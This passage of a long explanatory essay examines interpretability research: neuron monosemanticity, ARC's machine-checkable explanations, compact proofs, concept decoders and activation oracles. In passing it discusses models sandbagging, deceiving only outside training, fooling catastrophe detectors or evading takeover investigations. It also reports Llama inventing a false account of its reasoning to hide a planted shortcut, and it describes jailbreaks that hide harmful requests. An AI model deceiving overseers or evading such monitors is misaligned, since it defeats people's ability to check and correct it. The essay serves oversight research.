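A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In newer models such as Qwen3, a neuron multiplies two numbers together, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata counts the two directions separately. A hypothetical neuron that goes strongly positive on shipwrecks and strongly negative on recipes would have two clean poles, each with one job, even though the whole neuron responds to two unrelated things. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles are clean in only 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons could still have two jobs.

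Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and about 2–4% are "not yet understood". He acknowledges that these numbers depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Someone could call that one job with offshoots or three jobs.

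The 1.7% figure comes from a harder test than the 90% figure. In the 2023 procedure, a neuron could fail because it had no simple meaning, but a neuron with one main meaning could also fail if GPT-4 described it badly or the simulator used a good description badly. The blogger thezvi also argues, in *I Can See Everything*, that the two figures are not directly comparable.

Comparing 1.7% with 70% is a little fairer, because both figures are for GPT-2 XL. The model hasn't changed, and sampling error would normally shift a result from 500 neurons by only about four percentage points either way, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser definition or both. Running the 2023 scoring procedure on the new descriptions would show how much of it comes from the tools.

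Older results show how much the choice of definition alone can change the figures. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of an earlier paper, reports that a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in ordinary language models, and for 60% after a change to the function that neurons apply to their inputs. Cammarata notes that Anthropic later rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron scored 0. Counting every neuron for which a person could find a clear hypothesis would therefore have put the starting point far above 1.7%.

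### Who read the neurons?

Cammarata writes that "we can now understand most neurons" in very large models. Whether this is human understanding depends on who "we" are. AI tools did a good deal of the work, and the published figures don't include a count of neurons that a person read. For the GPT-2 XL sample, Hindustan Times reports only that Cammarata worked alongside modern AI tools. In his note on the Qwen3-32B figures, he describes a tool that judged the contexts in which neurons fire, and says that his own closer inspections covered "relatively small samples". In these samples, he estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

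The same note describes a mistake by the tool, which had marked some of the Titanic neuron's activations as an unrelated job because it used only the preceding text. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata says that apparently unrelated jobs nearly always turn out to be related when his team looks closely. He may well be right, but rechecking only the apparent failures can only raise the share of neurons counted as clean. To learn whether the tool also misses unrelated jobs, a person would have to recheck neurons that it passed.

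The technical companion that Cammarata promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results don't directly confirm the 70% or the 90%. The division of labour is clearer here. AI agents experiment on neurons and write the descriptions, and a judge model then uses each description in several tests.

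In the detection test, the judge had to tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but that comparison is fairly easy. Random passages seldom mention boats, so the description "boats" would score well even for a neuron that responds only to the Titanic.

A harder test had the judge simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put the simulated activations in its place. The simulations repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible repair would undo. For example, if switching off a neuron does 10 units of damage and the best possible repair would undo 8, the simulation undoes about 5.8. New text written from the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

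These results are evidence for explanatory optimism about single neurons. If a short description in plain English lets a model predict what a neuron does, a short and at least partly faithful description exists, whether a person or a model found it. But explanation utility is a gain in people's accuracy, and this test measured a model's. The agents and the judge may do well on it for thousands of neurons that no person has ever looked at.

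### Objections to the essay

Some people at AI companies were enthusiastic about the essay, but many interpretability researchers were less so. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

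Cammarata's note on the figures contains a partial answer. He grants that the share of clean neurons depends on what one counts as a single thing, but he doesn't think this matters much for interpretability. He cares more about why a neuron's meanings are grouped together. If they are related, a person can study the neuron directly, but if the network combined them arbitrarily, somebody has to separate them first.

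That is a reasonable defence of the claim about superposition. It supports the claim that people can now understand most neurons less well, because with enough ingenuity a person can find a relation between almost any two things. A fair test would settle on a description first and then check what else the neuron responds to. One of Cammarata's examples comes close. A neuron in a frontier model fired mostly on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

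Tigges and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by sorting a neuron's activity mainly by what it does in the network's circuits, and only secondarily by how similar the texts are. They find that most neurons have one function, or one that matters far more than the rest. Their claim is weaker than the essay's title suggests. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and argue only that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions that a short description can capture.

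Two weeks later, two researchers at Anthropic published an example that supports looking at what neurons do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and a prompt about the author of a Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but both times the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. An older automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John.

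In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This measure differs from the earlier ones because it covers what a neuron contributes on a single occasion. A neuron that never contributes two unrelated concepts at once could still do unrelated things on different occasions.

### From readable neurons to a readable network

Nanda has another objection, which would apply even if every neuron had a good label. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that they have the complete picture. He suggests that a neuron that recognises pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

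The example is contrived, but it uses an ordinary mechanism. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 1 when its object is present and 0 otherwise. A later neuron adds the two activations, subtracts 1.5 and turns any negative result into 0. A pointed object or a sock alone gives −0.5, which becomes 0. Together they give 0.5, and the later neuron fires. The labels "pointed objects" and "socks" are both correct, but a person who knows only these labels can't predict what happens when the two objects appear together, because that depends on the connections. Checking combinations one at a time soon becomes impractical, since 30 neurons that are each on or off have more than a billion combinations.

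Someone could also read the connections, and then label the later neuron. People do this when they trace a circuit, and it works when the circuit is small. Whether it works for a whole model depends partly on how many neurons take part in each step.

Tigges and colleagues studied a model in which each layer selects groups of neurons to process each token. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the activations in these groups, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. This is encouraging, but 7.8% is still 320 of 4,096 neurons in every layer for every token. In a model with 40 such layers, that makes 12,800 neurons for one token, and reading their labels at ten seconds each would take about 36 hours. Many single predictions probably have a simpler explanation, since most of those neurons may have little to do with the word a researcher cares about.

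The list of neurons doesn't get shorter in larger models. In a small replication, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose about twentyfold. The post comes from a little-known account and other researchers have yet to repeat the measurements, so its exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

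Cammarata thinks a network's size makes it easier to understand. In passages that thezvi quotes, he compares interpretability to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which each piece of understanding constrains the rest. Bigger models also learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, such as deception, because the building blocks of deceptive behaviour may not match the concept of deception people start with.

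The crossword comparison gives a good reason to expect more accurate labels, because an AI interpreter can notice and correct a description of one neuron that conflicts with what its neighbours do. But correct labels for every neuron would still fill a very long document. At ten words per neuron, the labels for GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, would come to about three million words, or 30 long books, without describing any connections. If the neurons were narrower, each label would be simpler, but there would be more of them. An AI system might use all the labels at once, but a person would have to rely on a summary, which might leave out something like the sock.

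Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so no single neuron holds the fact. They also found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person who has found them can follow how the model recalls it. But this explains the recall of only one fact, and a large model recalls millions.

This helps to explain why estimates of how much people understand can differ so much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on formal explanations of networks, wrote in response to the essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The remark appears in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Researchers could have good labels for 90% of a model's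 neuron poles and still be able to explain very little of what the neurons compute together.

Cammarata ends his argument by suggesting that studying neurons and circuits directly might be most of what interpretability needs, a step he labels highly speculative. He makes a less speculative claim about one whole network, writing that the retrained InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He has spent thousands of hours on that model, and it is far smaller than a modern language model. Others could test how well he understands it by changing some of its connections and asking him to predict, without his tools, what it will now get wrong.

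## Can a machine certify an explanation no one can read?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Jacob Hilton works, wants explanations of the largest models, even if no one can read those explanations. Unlike Cammarata, ARC doesn't need a person to understand the network. A program would use the explanation to calculate how the model behaves and give people the answer.

### Explanation as a search problem

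In the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Paul Christiano argues that finding any explanation is probably much easier than finding one people can comprehend. Dropping the requirement that people can understand the explanation keeps every readable candidate and allows unreadable ones too. His one reservation is that ARC needs explanations that are valid by a formal standard, which an explanation that satisfies a person may not meet.

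If humans don't need to read the explanations, the search for them can also be automated. Suppose ARC had an exact definition of an explanation and a program, the verifier, that scored candidates against it. Finding an explanation would then be a search problem, like finding weights that give a network a low error. Developers already find such weights by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps that each tend to reduce the error.

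Finding an explanation can be harder than checking one, so Christiano needs a reason to think the search would be feasible. His example is the fact that "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in GPT-3's output. Explaining this might take as many numbers as the model has weights, 175 billion, which is far too many for a person to read. But if the explanation is no larger than the model, a blind search would find it in about the time a blind search would take to find the model. He hopes something similar holds for gradient descent, so that developers could build the explanation during training and each change to the model would require only an equally small change to the explanation.

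Christiano then gives a counterexample to his own premise. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Writing down the rules takes perhaps 200 bits, but explaining some regularity in the grid may require a particular pattern of 250 cells, so an explanation can be longer than the thing it explains. He replies that such a pattern can matter only if it often turns up by chance while the grid runs, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find it. He conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. He calls this plausible and says he has found no clear counterexample, which is a fairly weak reason to believe it.

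The explanation also has to be specific. Suppose a model often predicts that a smiling face will appear on a camera. It might do so because it infers that a person is standing there or that someone will tamper with the camera. The predictions are the same in both cases, so measuring their accuracy can't show which inference the model made. An explanation of how the model arrives at the prediction could show this, even if only a program used it.

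### Two neurons and a correlation

ARC's explanations are heuristic, meaning they support an estimate without proving it. The estimate starts from a default assumption, usually that two things are independent, and changes when the explanation gives a reason they aren't.

Suppose two neurons each receive a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with about two-thirds of its values between −1 and 1. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. We want to know the average product of their outputs. Each neuron's average output is 0.399, so if the two inputs are independent, the average product is 0.399 × 0.399, or 0.159.

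Now suppose the weights show that both inputs draw on some of the same earlier neurons, which gives them a correlation of 0.5. High values then tend to occur together, so the average product must be larger. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use a general formula for this kind of correction. For two ReLUs and a correlation r, its first terms are:

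average product ≈ 0.159 + 0.25r + 0.08r²

With r = 0.5, this is 0.159 + 0.125 + 0.020 = 0.304. If the correlation is 1, both neurons receive the same number, and the average product is exactly 0.5. The three terms give only 0.489 because the omitted terms matter more when the correlation is close to 1.

These figures come from applying a fixed rule to the explanation, without running the neurons. Here the explanation is a single fact, the correlation, and a person can easily follow the calculation. For a large network, the explanation might contain billions of such facts, and a program could apply the rule to them just as well.

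But a heuristic explanation can be incomplete without anything in the calculation showing it. If the inputs had a correlation of 0.5 and the explanation left it out, the estimate would stay at 0.159, about half the true value.

### What a full proof costs

A proof avoids that risk by covering the worst case. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind language models. These transformers read a short list of whole numbers and output the largest, so they do much the same job as Tom's circuit.

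The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or nearly 17 million, and each extra number multiplies this by 64. Such a proof neither requires nor provides any understanding of the network. A shorter proof has to use the network's mechanism, which is roughly to give the most weight to the largest number and copy that number to the output. The proof can check how far each smaller number could draw weight away from a larger one, and then combine the worst cases. This takes far fewer steps, but the guaranteed accuracy is usually lower because the proof allows for worst cases that may never occur together.

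The team devised 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more insight into the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a better guarantee. This is good news for people who want understanding, since the shortest proofs for these networks came with the best explanations. But this may not last, because people devised the strategies, so a short proof could only use what people had understood. A machine might find a short proof that depends on something nobody has thought of.

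In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues then applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proofs ran about three times faster than trying every pair of rearrangements, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from earlier researchers' published explanations of such networks alone. People had found those explanations convincing, so formal checking can also aid human understanding by showing where an explanation is incomplete.

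Small leftover errors make it hard to extend such proofs to bigger networks. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and the explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could change that lead by up to 0.01 either way. A proof must allow for all 100 pushing in the wrong direction, which could reduce the lead by 1 and overturn the answer. If the effects are independent and equally likely to push either way, their total will typically be about 0.1 or less and almost never reach 0.5. So the network may be right nearly every time even though this proof guarantees nothing. A heuristic explanation can assume the effects are independent, which makes it more practical for a large network but leaves it open to the kind of mistake shown in the two-neuron example.

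### Estimates without samples

Because its estimates can be wrong, ARC compares them with random sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling could in the same time. An explanation could meet this standard by simply containing the answer, so ARC requires it to work for randomly chosen questions about the network.

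ARC also requires the program to work out its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation contains only a crude argument that the average output is 0, and the program then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's program should count those hundred outputs but keep estimating an average of 0 for all other inputs, because the explanation doesn't yet give any reason to expect the same output from them. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and the program needs that explanation before it can answer 1.

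Knowing the structure helps most with rare events. In ARC's example, a program called a catastrophe detector examines a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. The conditions are independent and each has a one-in-a-million chance, so the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three chances separately with about three million samples, instead of the roughly 10^18 they would otherwise need. A developer who relies on samples may also never see the dangerous event, and so never train the model to avoid it.

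ARC says it wants a full understanding of neural networks that an algorithm can use, rather than human understanding. It believes that networks will generally contain structures too complex for a person to understand fully, and that the explanation may be as incomprehensible as the network. It says most other interpretability researchers want a partial understanding that people can have.

By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that matched sampling on several mathematical problems. One problem was to estimate the chance that a random point lies on the right side of every plane in a set placed at random. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published a stronger result for multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. The networks had random weights and received random inputs from the standard normal distribution. Their method starts with the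 averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, much as in the two-neuron example. It can also track more complicated relations among three or more neurons.

In a wide random network, the correlation between two different neurons is usually small, so leaving out the later terms of the formula causes little error. But the method also uses each neuron's correlation with itself, which is 1, and there the missing terms cause an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues calculate these cases separately. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the method no longer did as well as sampling in very wide networks.

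For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of under 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event.

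These savings are in arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a plain account of the same work, notes in a footnote that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the team made no serious effort to optimise it for real hardware.

A more important limitation is that the networks were untrained. Random weights contain no learned structure to explain, so ARC leaves the explanation empty. The results are good evidence that a program can calculate behaviour from weights without samples, but they don't show whether a trained network has an explanation that such a program could use, or whether anyone could find it. ARC compares the random case to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, following the network through training, to be much harder. By the end of 2025, it had made progress on a network with one very wide hidden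 layer in which training changes only the final weights, but had not solved even that case.

### Trained networks, small and large

ARC has studied some trained networks by hand. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put a lot of effort into understanding one with 432 weights and failed.

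ARC defines full understanding without mentioning a person. It counts the bits of surprise that remain, where one bit is as surprising as correctly calling a coin toss. One network in the collection has 10 weights, picks the smaller of two numbers, and errs about once in 13,000 times. To explain this, ARC's researchers checked 14 yes-or-no facts about the sizes and signs of the weights, which added 14 bits. They made four more comparisons, for 4 bits, and found that two pairs of quantities matched to within one part in 2,048, for 22 bits. From these facts they could calculate the error rate almost exactly, so the total was about 40 bits. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no more than the bits of selection that training put into the weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

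In the network with 432 weights, two of the 16 neurons together keep a running maximum that starts at zero, just as Tom's circuit does. The researchers worked out the roles of three more neurons, but most of the other 11 have too many connections for the same approach. Someone who has read this analysis understands part of the network and could answer some new questions about it. ARC still calls the explanation incomplete, because nobody has turned it into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, which is 95.3%. ARC says that even an estimate that only matched sampling here would be a major breakthrough. A person can therefore understand part of a network without being able to estimate its accuracy, which a program could do even if no one understood the network.

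Christiano defended the programme when he returned to lead ARC in August 2026. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how powerful models behave in training, use them to predict how the models will generalise to new situations, and train against those predictions. The plan rests mainly on two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding good explanations for neural networks is practical.

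He thinks the first bet is very likely correct. When a calculation or simulation has given a surprising result, mathematicians and physicists have nearly always come to understand it well enough that their analysis roughly agreed with the result. That record is impressive, but it consists of cases where people found the explanation and could follow it, so it is better evidence that surprising facts have explanations people can read than that facts about a model with trillions of weights have explanations no one can read. The record is also selective, because researchers tend to choose problems they have some hope of solving.

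The second bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Christiano considers this bet riskier and less than 50% likely to hold. Mathematicians have explained by hand the phenomena they found by hand, so he hopes gradient descent can also be used to explain what it finds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile anyway, partly because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before then. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

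Size isn't in itself a problem for this plan. A larger model would need more computation to explain, but ARC is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training does. If finding the explanation took as long as training the model, the cost would double, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. But in the comments on Christiano's post, ARC's side acknowledged that it can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone.

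One person in the same discussion claimed to have done it. According to their summary, which an AI model wrote, their tool calculated the 432-weight network's accuracy from the weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure from sampling. The summary called this match a certificate, but the code was private, so readers couldn't rerun it. A figure from a million random samples would typically be off by about 0.0002, so agreement to six decimal places would be a remarkable coincidence unless both figures came from the same inputs. The claim may still be right, but the result isn't a certificate unless other people can run the check.

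### Is the estimate a certificate?

ARC's estimates may not be certificates either, even if its research programme succeeds. Christiano's original argument relied on a verifier, but an appendix to *Competing with sampling* says that the program making the estimate needn't be able to verify the explanation it receives.

ARC gives two reasons. First, a proof that a method of producing explanations gives accurate estimates on average across training runs already supports those estimates. Second, some facts about a network have no short proof. Suppose a developer tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. A program that monitored the selection could record that the network is unusual. A second program that has only the network and this record can't confirm it without a lot of computation, so it has to accept the record without checking it.

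Checking such claims would multiply the running time by roughly the number of weights. For Kimi K3, that would be a factor of 2.8 trillion, and ARC doesn't expect anyone to have enough compute for this kind of increase.

People would then have a proof about the method, which they could check and perhaps understand, but no separate check of the result for the model in front of them. Wu and colleagues' theorem is an early example. It limits the average error over random choices of weights, for networks whose neurons apply polynomials rather than ReLUs, and the error for a particular network could be much larger. An average guarantee is good enough for many purposes, but it is less reassuring if a model might be an exception because it is trying to avoid detection. To address this, ARC wants to build the explanation during training, so that it takes account of how training selected the model.

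Advocates of verified claims can correctly point out that people rely on instruments in this way all the time, and that a human expert's explanation comes with no guarantee. But a tested instrument has a record on cases where people know the answer, and nobody has such a record for large trained networks yet.

### Who writes the claim?

Someone also has to decide what the program should estimate. Chess is a favourable case because its rules fit on a page, so a person can know exactly what "this network beats that one 60% of the time" means without understanding how either network plays. Similarly, the four colour theorem is easy to state although nobody can survey all of its proof. ARC expects that an explanation of a chess network would let a program predict the win rate with less computation than playing many games would take.

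In the discussion of Christiano's post, someone asked how the approach would show that a network had decided not to play well. ARC's side replied that the word "trying" would never appear in the output. People would instead ask how likely the network was to win a given game, and that probability would drop in games where it wasn't trying, because a correct explanation has to include whatever causes it to lose. To check for an attempt to take over, they might similarly ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong.

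This is an ingenious way to get useful answers from an unreadable explanation. But people have to know which question to ask, and a low chance of winning doesn't show whether a network is losing on purpose or in a hopeless position. ARC's side also pointed out that, in the takeover case, an AI might take over in a way that an investigation would miss. They suggested asking what would happen if people shut down every AI system and investigated at the most revealing moment, but said that even this was far from bulletproof.

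Outside games, the claim itself can be hard to understand. In *Competing with sampling*, it would have the form "on inputs of this kind, the catastrophe detector fires less than once in a trillion times". The detector could be a group of GPT-5 systems that investigate what the model did, and anyone who accepted the claim would then be relying on the judgement of several more networks that nobody can read. If the model were smart enough to fool the detector, the claim could be true even if catastrophes were common. ARC has a separate plan for this problem.

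The phrase "inputs of this kind" can also hide assumptions that greatly change the risk. If the three one-in-a-million conditions are independent, all three hold once in 10^18 times. But if something users do brings about all three at once, they hold together once in a million times, which is a trillion times as often. A good explanation has an advantage over a collection of test results here because a program could use it to recalculate the risk for new inputs without waiting for a disaster, just as we could recalculate the product of the two neurons for a new correlation. However, someone has to describe the new inputs first.

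ARC said it hopes to define a training objective that covers situations nobody can reproduce in the laboratory, such as one in which a model tells the truth only while it believes it is in training. There is no formal description of the real world, as there is of chess positions or normally distributed numbers, so ARC would have to use machine learning to produce hypotheses about it. ARC acknowledges that it would then matter how well those hypotheses generalise. Wu and colleagues also list as a key challenge inputs for which researchers have only examples and no formula.

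An objector in the discussion saw a deeper problem. Whether an employee acted as the manager intended depends on facts outside the employee's head, such as what the request was for, whether the manager was mistaken, how the action affected other people and whether there was time to ask. The corresponding facts about an AI aren't in its weights. The objector accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrow claims, such as that a system never took an irreversible step without confirmation. But people would still have to decide which narrow claims mattered and whether together they were enough to establish good behaviour.

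This is a good objection to treating a certificate as conclusive, though it applies just as much to explanations that people can read. A person who understood every weight would also have to decide what counted as acting as the manager intended. But that person might notice something troubling they hadn't thought to ask about, while someone who receives only answers to formal questions would have to ask the right question first.

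Another participant asked what would ensure that a formal claim keeps its intended meaning. ARC's side answered that it is starting with computations, where definitions are exact, and will then move on to things people can observe. The hardest part is referring to something behind the observations, such as the presence of a diamond. ARC would like to define that as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe. ARC's side has some ideas about why this should work but said they are far from complete. The participant wasn't fully satisfied and replied that a mechanism that reliably detects what researchers have labelled "diamond" might be tracking diamonds, pictures of diamonds or a habit of the people who labelled the data. A verifier can confirm that the mechanism matches the labels, but it can't check whether the labels reflect what people meant.

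## How well do AI-written explanations hold up when checked?

Almost no AI-written explanations come with a proof, or even an estimate of the kind ARC hopes to calculate. Researchers score them with tests instead, and a good score can mean that the explanation predicts what the network does, that it matches what human experts wrote about the same network, or that it describes the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

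In Tom's circuit, the description "returns the largest number in the list" predicts every output on lists of prices but leaves out the mechanism. If a researcher had published that description, an AI interpreter that repeated it would match the experts perfectly. An AI interpreter that reported the running value instead would be right, but might be marked wrong because its answer differed from the published one.

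### Sixteen concepts per token

One way to get explanations that predict behaviour is to train an AI interpreter to make predictions. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The target network is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. At each token, an encoder compares the activation in one middle layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, with 32,768 learned directions, which the team calls concepts. It keeps the 16 most active concepts and sets the rest to 0.

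A decoder then answers questions in English, such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?" The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives only the question and the list of concepts, so all its information about the original activations must come from the list. The encoder produces the list without access to the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to it. Sixteen concepts per token is a short list, but a 16-token passage can produce up to 256 entries.

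Nobody has a large collection of correct answers about what activations mean, so the team began with a task that needs no labels. They cut passages from FineWeb, a collection of web text, into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama read the first two pieces, the encoder turned its activations on the middle piece into concepts, and the decoder had to predict the last piece. The encoder and decoder trained together, on 72 million tokens in the version the team went on to use. The team then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on SynthSys, a set of dialogues in which Llama has assumed something about the user, such as whether they are married. They used 78 such attributes for training and held out gender and age for testing.

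In the web-text task, the right answer is what the writer of the passage wrote, which may differ from what Llama would have written, so the task isn't exactly a test of Llama's behaviour. The team also tried training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions, which worked slightly less well.

On the questions about gender and age, the decoder did about as well as LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder reads the full activations. So reducing the activations to 16 concepts did not lower accuracy much on this task.

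Harder tests covered cases where asking Llama itself doesn't help much. In one, the team hid 50 harmful requests inside three kinds of jailbreak (prompts that trick a model into doing something it would normally refuse) and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the jailbreak presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder revealed it 50% of the time, while the other methods all stayed below 30%. But when the jailbreak scattered the request through a word game, the decoder did more than three times as well if it read the activations directly, without the 16-concept limit.

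In another test, the team asked Llama for very large primes, such as the 9,973rd, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a mathematical trick. The decoder was much better at revealing the hint, but it again did best without the limit. This is awkward for anyone who wants a readable explanation, because the version without the limit has no list to read.

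The list can also be hard for a person to use. The team labelled all the concepts automatically, using a procedure that relies on the simulation score. For one message, Llama inferred that the user was male, and the relevant concepts had labels about the token "Jeff" and the name "Luis". A reader might guess that the link is male names or conclude that the user is called Luis.

Huang and colleagues suggest using the list to check surprising answers. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it typically cites the user's safety. But when the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the decoder's answers gave legal liability as the reason for refusing. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentions legal contexts. The researchers count this as independent support because the labels came from a separate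 process.

The support is weaker than it looks. The same label also mentions tokens like the full stop, so if the requests end in full stops, as the team's printed example does, the concept might be active for that reason alone. Counting how often it is active on harmless requests would help settle this. And since the decoder reads the concept, the agreement between the two doesn't show why Llama refused. It may only show where the decoder's answer came from.

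Better evidence supports another of the decoder's answers. Llama often rates 9.11 as greater than 9.9. When the team asked what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates around 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Reading the numbers as dates would explain the error, because 11 September comes after 9 September. Earlier researchers had suppressed Llama's date-related neurons, which corrected the error. The evidence for this mechanism comes from their intervention, and the decoder's answer agrees with it.

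### Training an assistant end to end

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, wants researchers to train many assistants like this one. He argues that experiments can settle many interpretability questions, and that results a computer can check can also be used for training. For example, an assistant could be given a description of a behaviour and choose which neurons to switch off. It would be rewarded according to how much that behaviour changed and penalised if unrelated behaviours changed too. Agents such as MAIA rely on general-purpose models not trained for this work, whereas a specialised assistant could keep improving with more data and computing power.

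Steinhardt sees this as a middle way between researchers who judge interpretability by measurable results on safety problems and those who want to understand a network completely from the bottom up. The assistant would aim for complete understanding, and people could often test its answers to their questions. The paper says that if an assistant succeeds at such tasks, "its competence implies understanding".

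That seems partly right. An assistant that reliably finds the neurons behind a behaviour has learned something true about the network, since a merely plausible story wouldn't earn the reward. But how much it has learned depends on the task. A decoder trained to predict the next piece of a web page might recover the previous piece from the activations and continue it, without learning anything about how Llama would continue it. Any understanding is also the assistant's, and a person who reads its answers could, like Nadia, know what the circuit does without knowing when it will fail.

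Steinhardt also considers how to make explanations useful to people. The encoder learns concepts that are useful to their reader, which in this system is a language model that Huang and colleagues call a very rough proxy for a human. If a person did the decoder's job, training would favour concepts that the person could use. Steinhardt also suggests rewarding assistants for how well people perform with their help, perhaps with a language model in place of the people. This would come close to training on explanation utility. In the experiments so far, the decoder made the predictions, and another model, GPT-5-mini, graded its answers to the harder tests. The results therefore support claims about prediction but don't show that a person could predict anything better.

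### Translating activations into English

Other AI interpreters don't use a list of concepts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. The roughly one million training examples included questions about that model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved guessing the words before or after a passage.

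The team then tested these oracles on models with secrets, which the oracles hadn't been trained on. One group of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. That is a big improvement, but nearly four in five answers were still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrong, doesn't learn to express uncertainty and doesn't show how it reached an answer. A reader therefore needs other evidence to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

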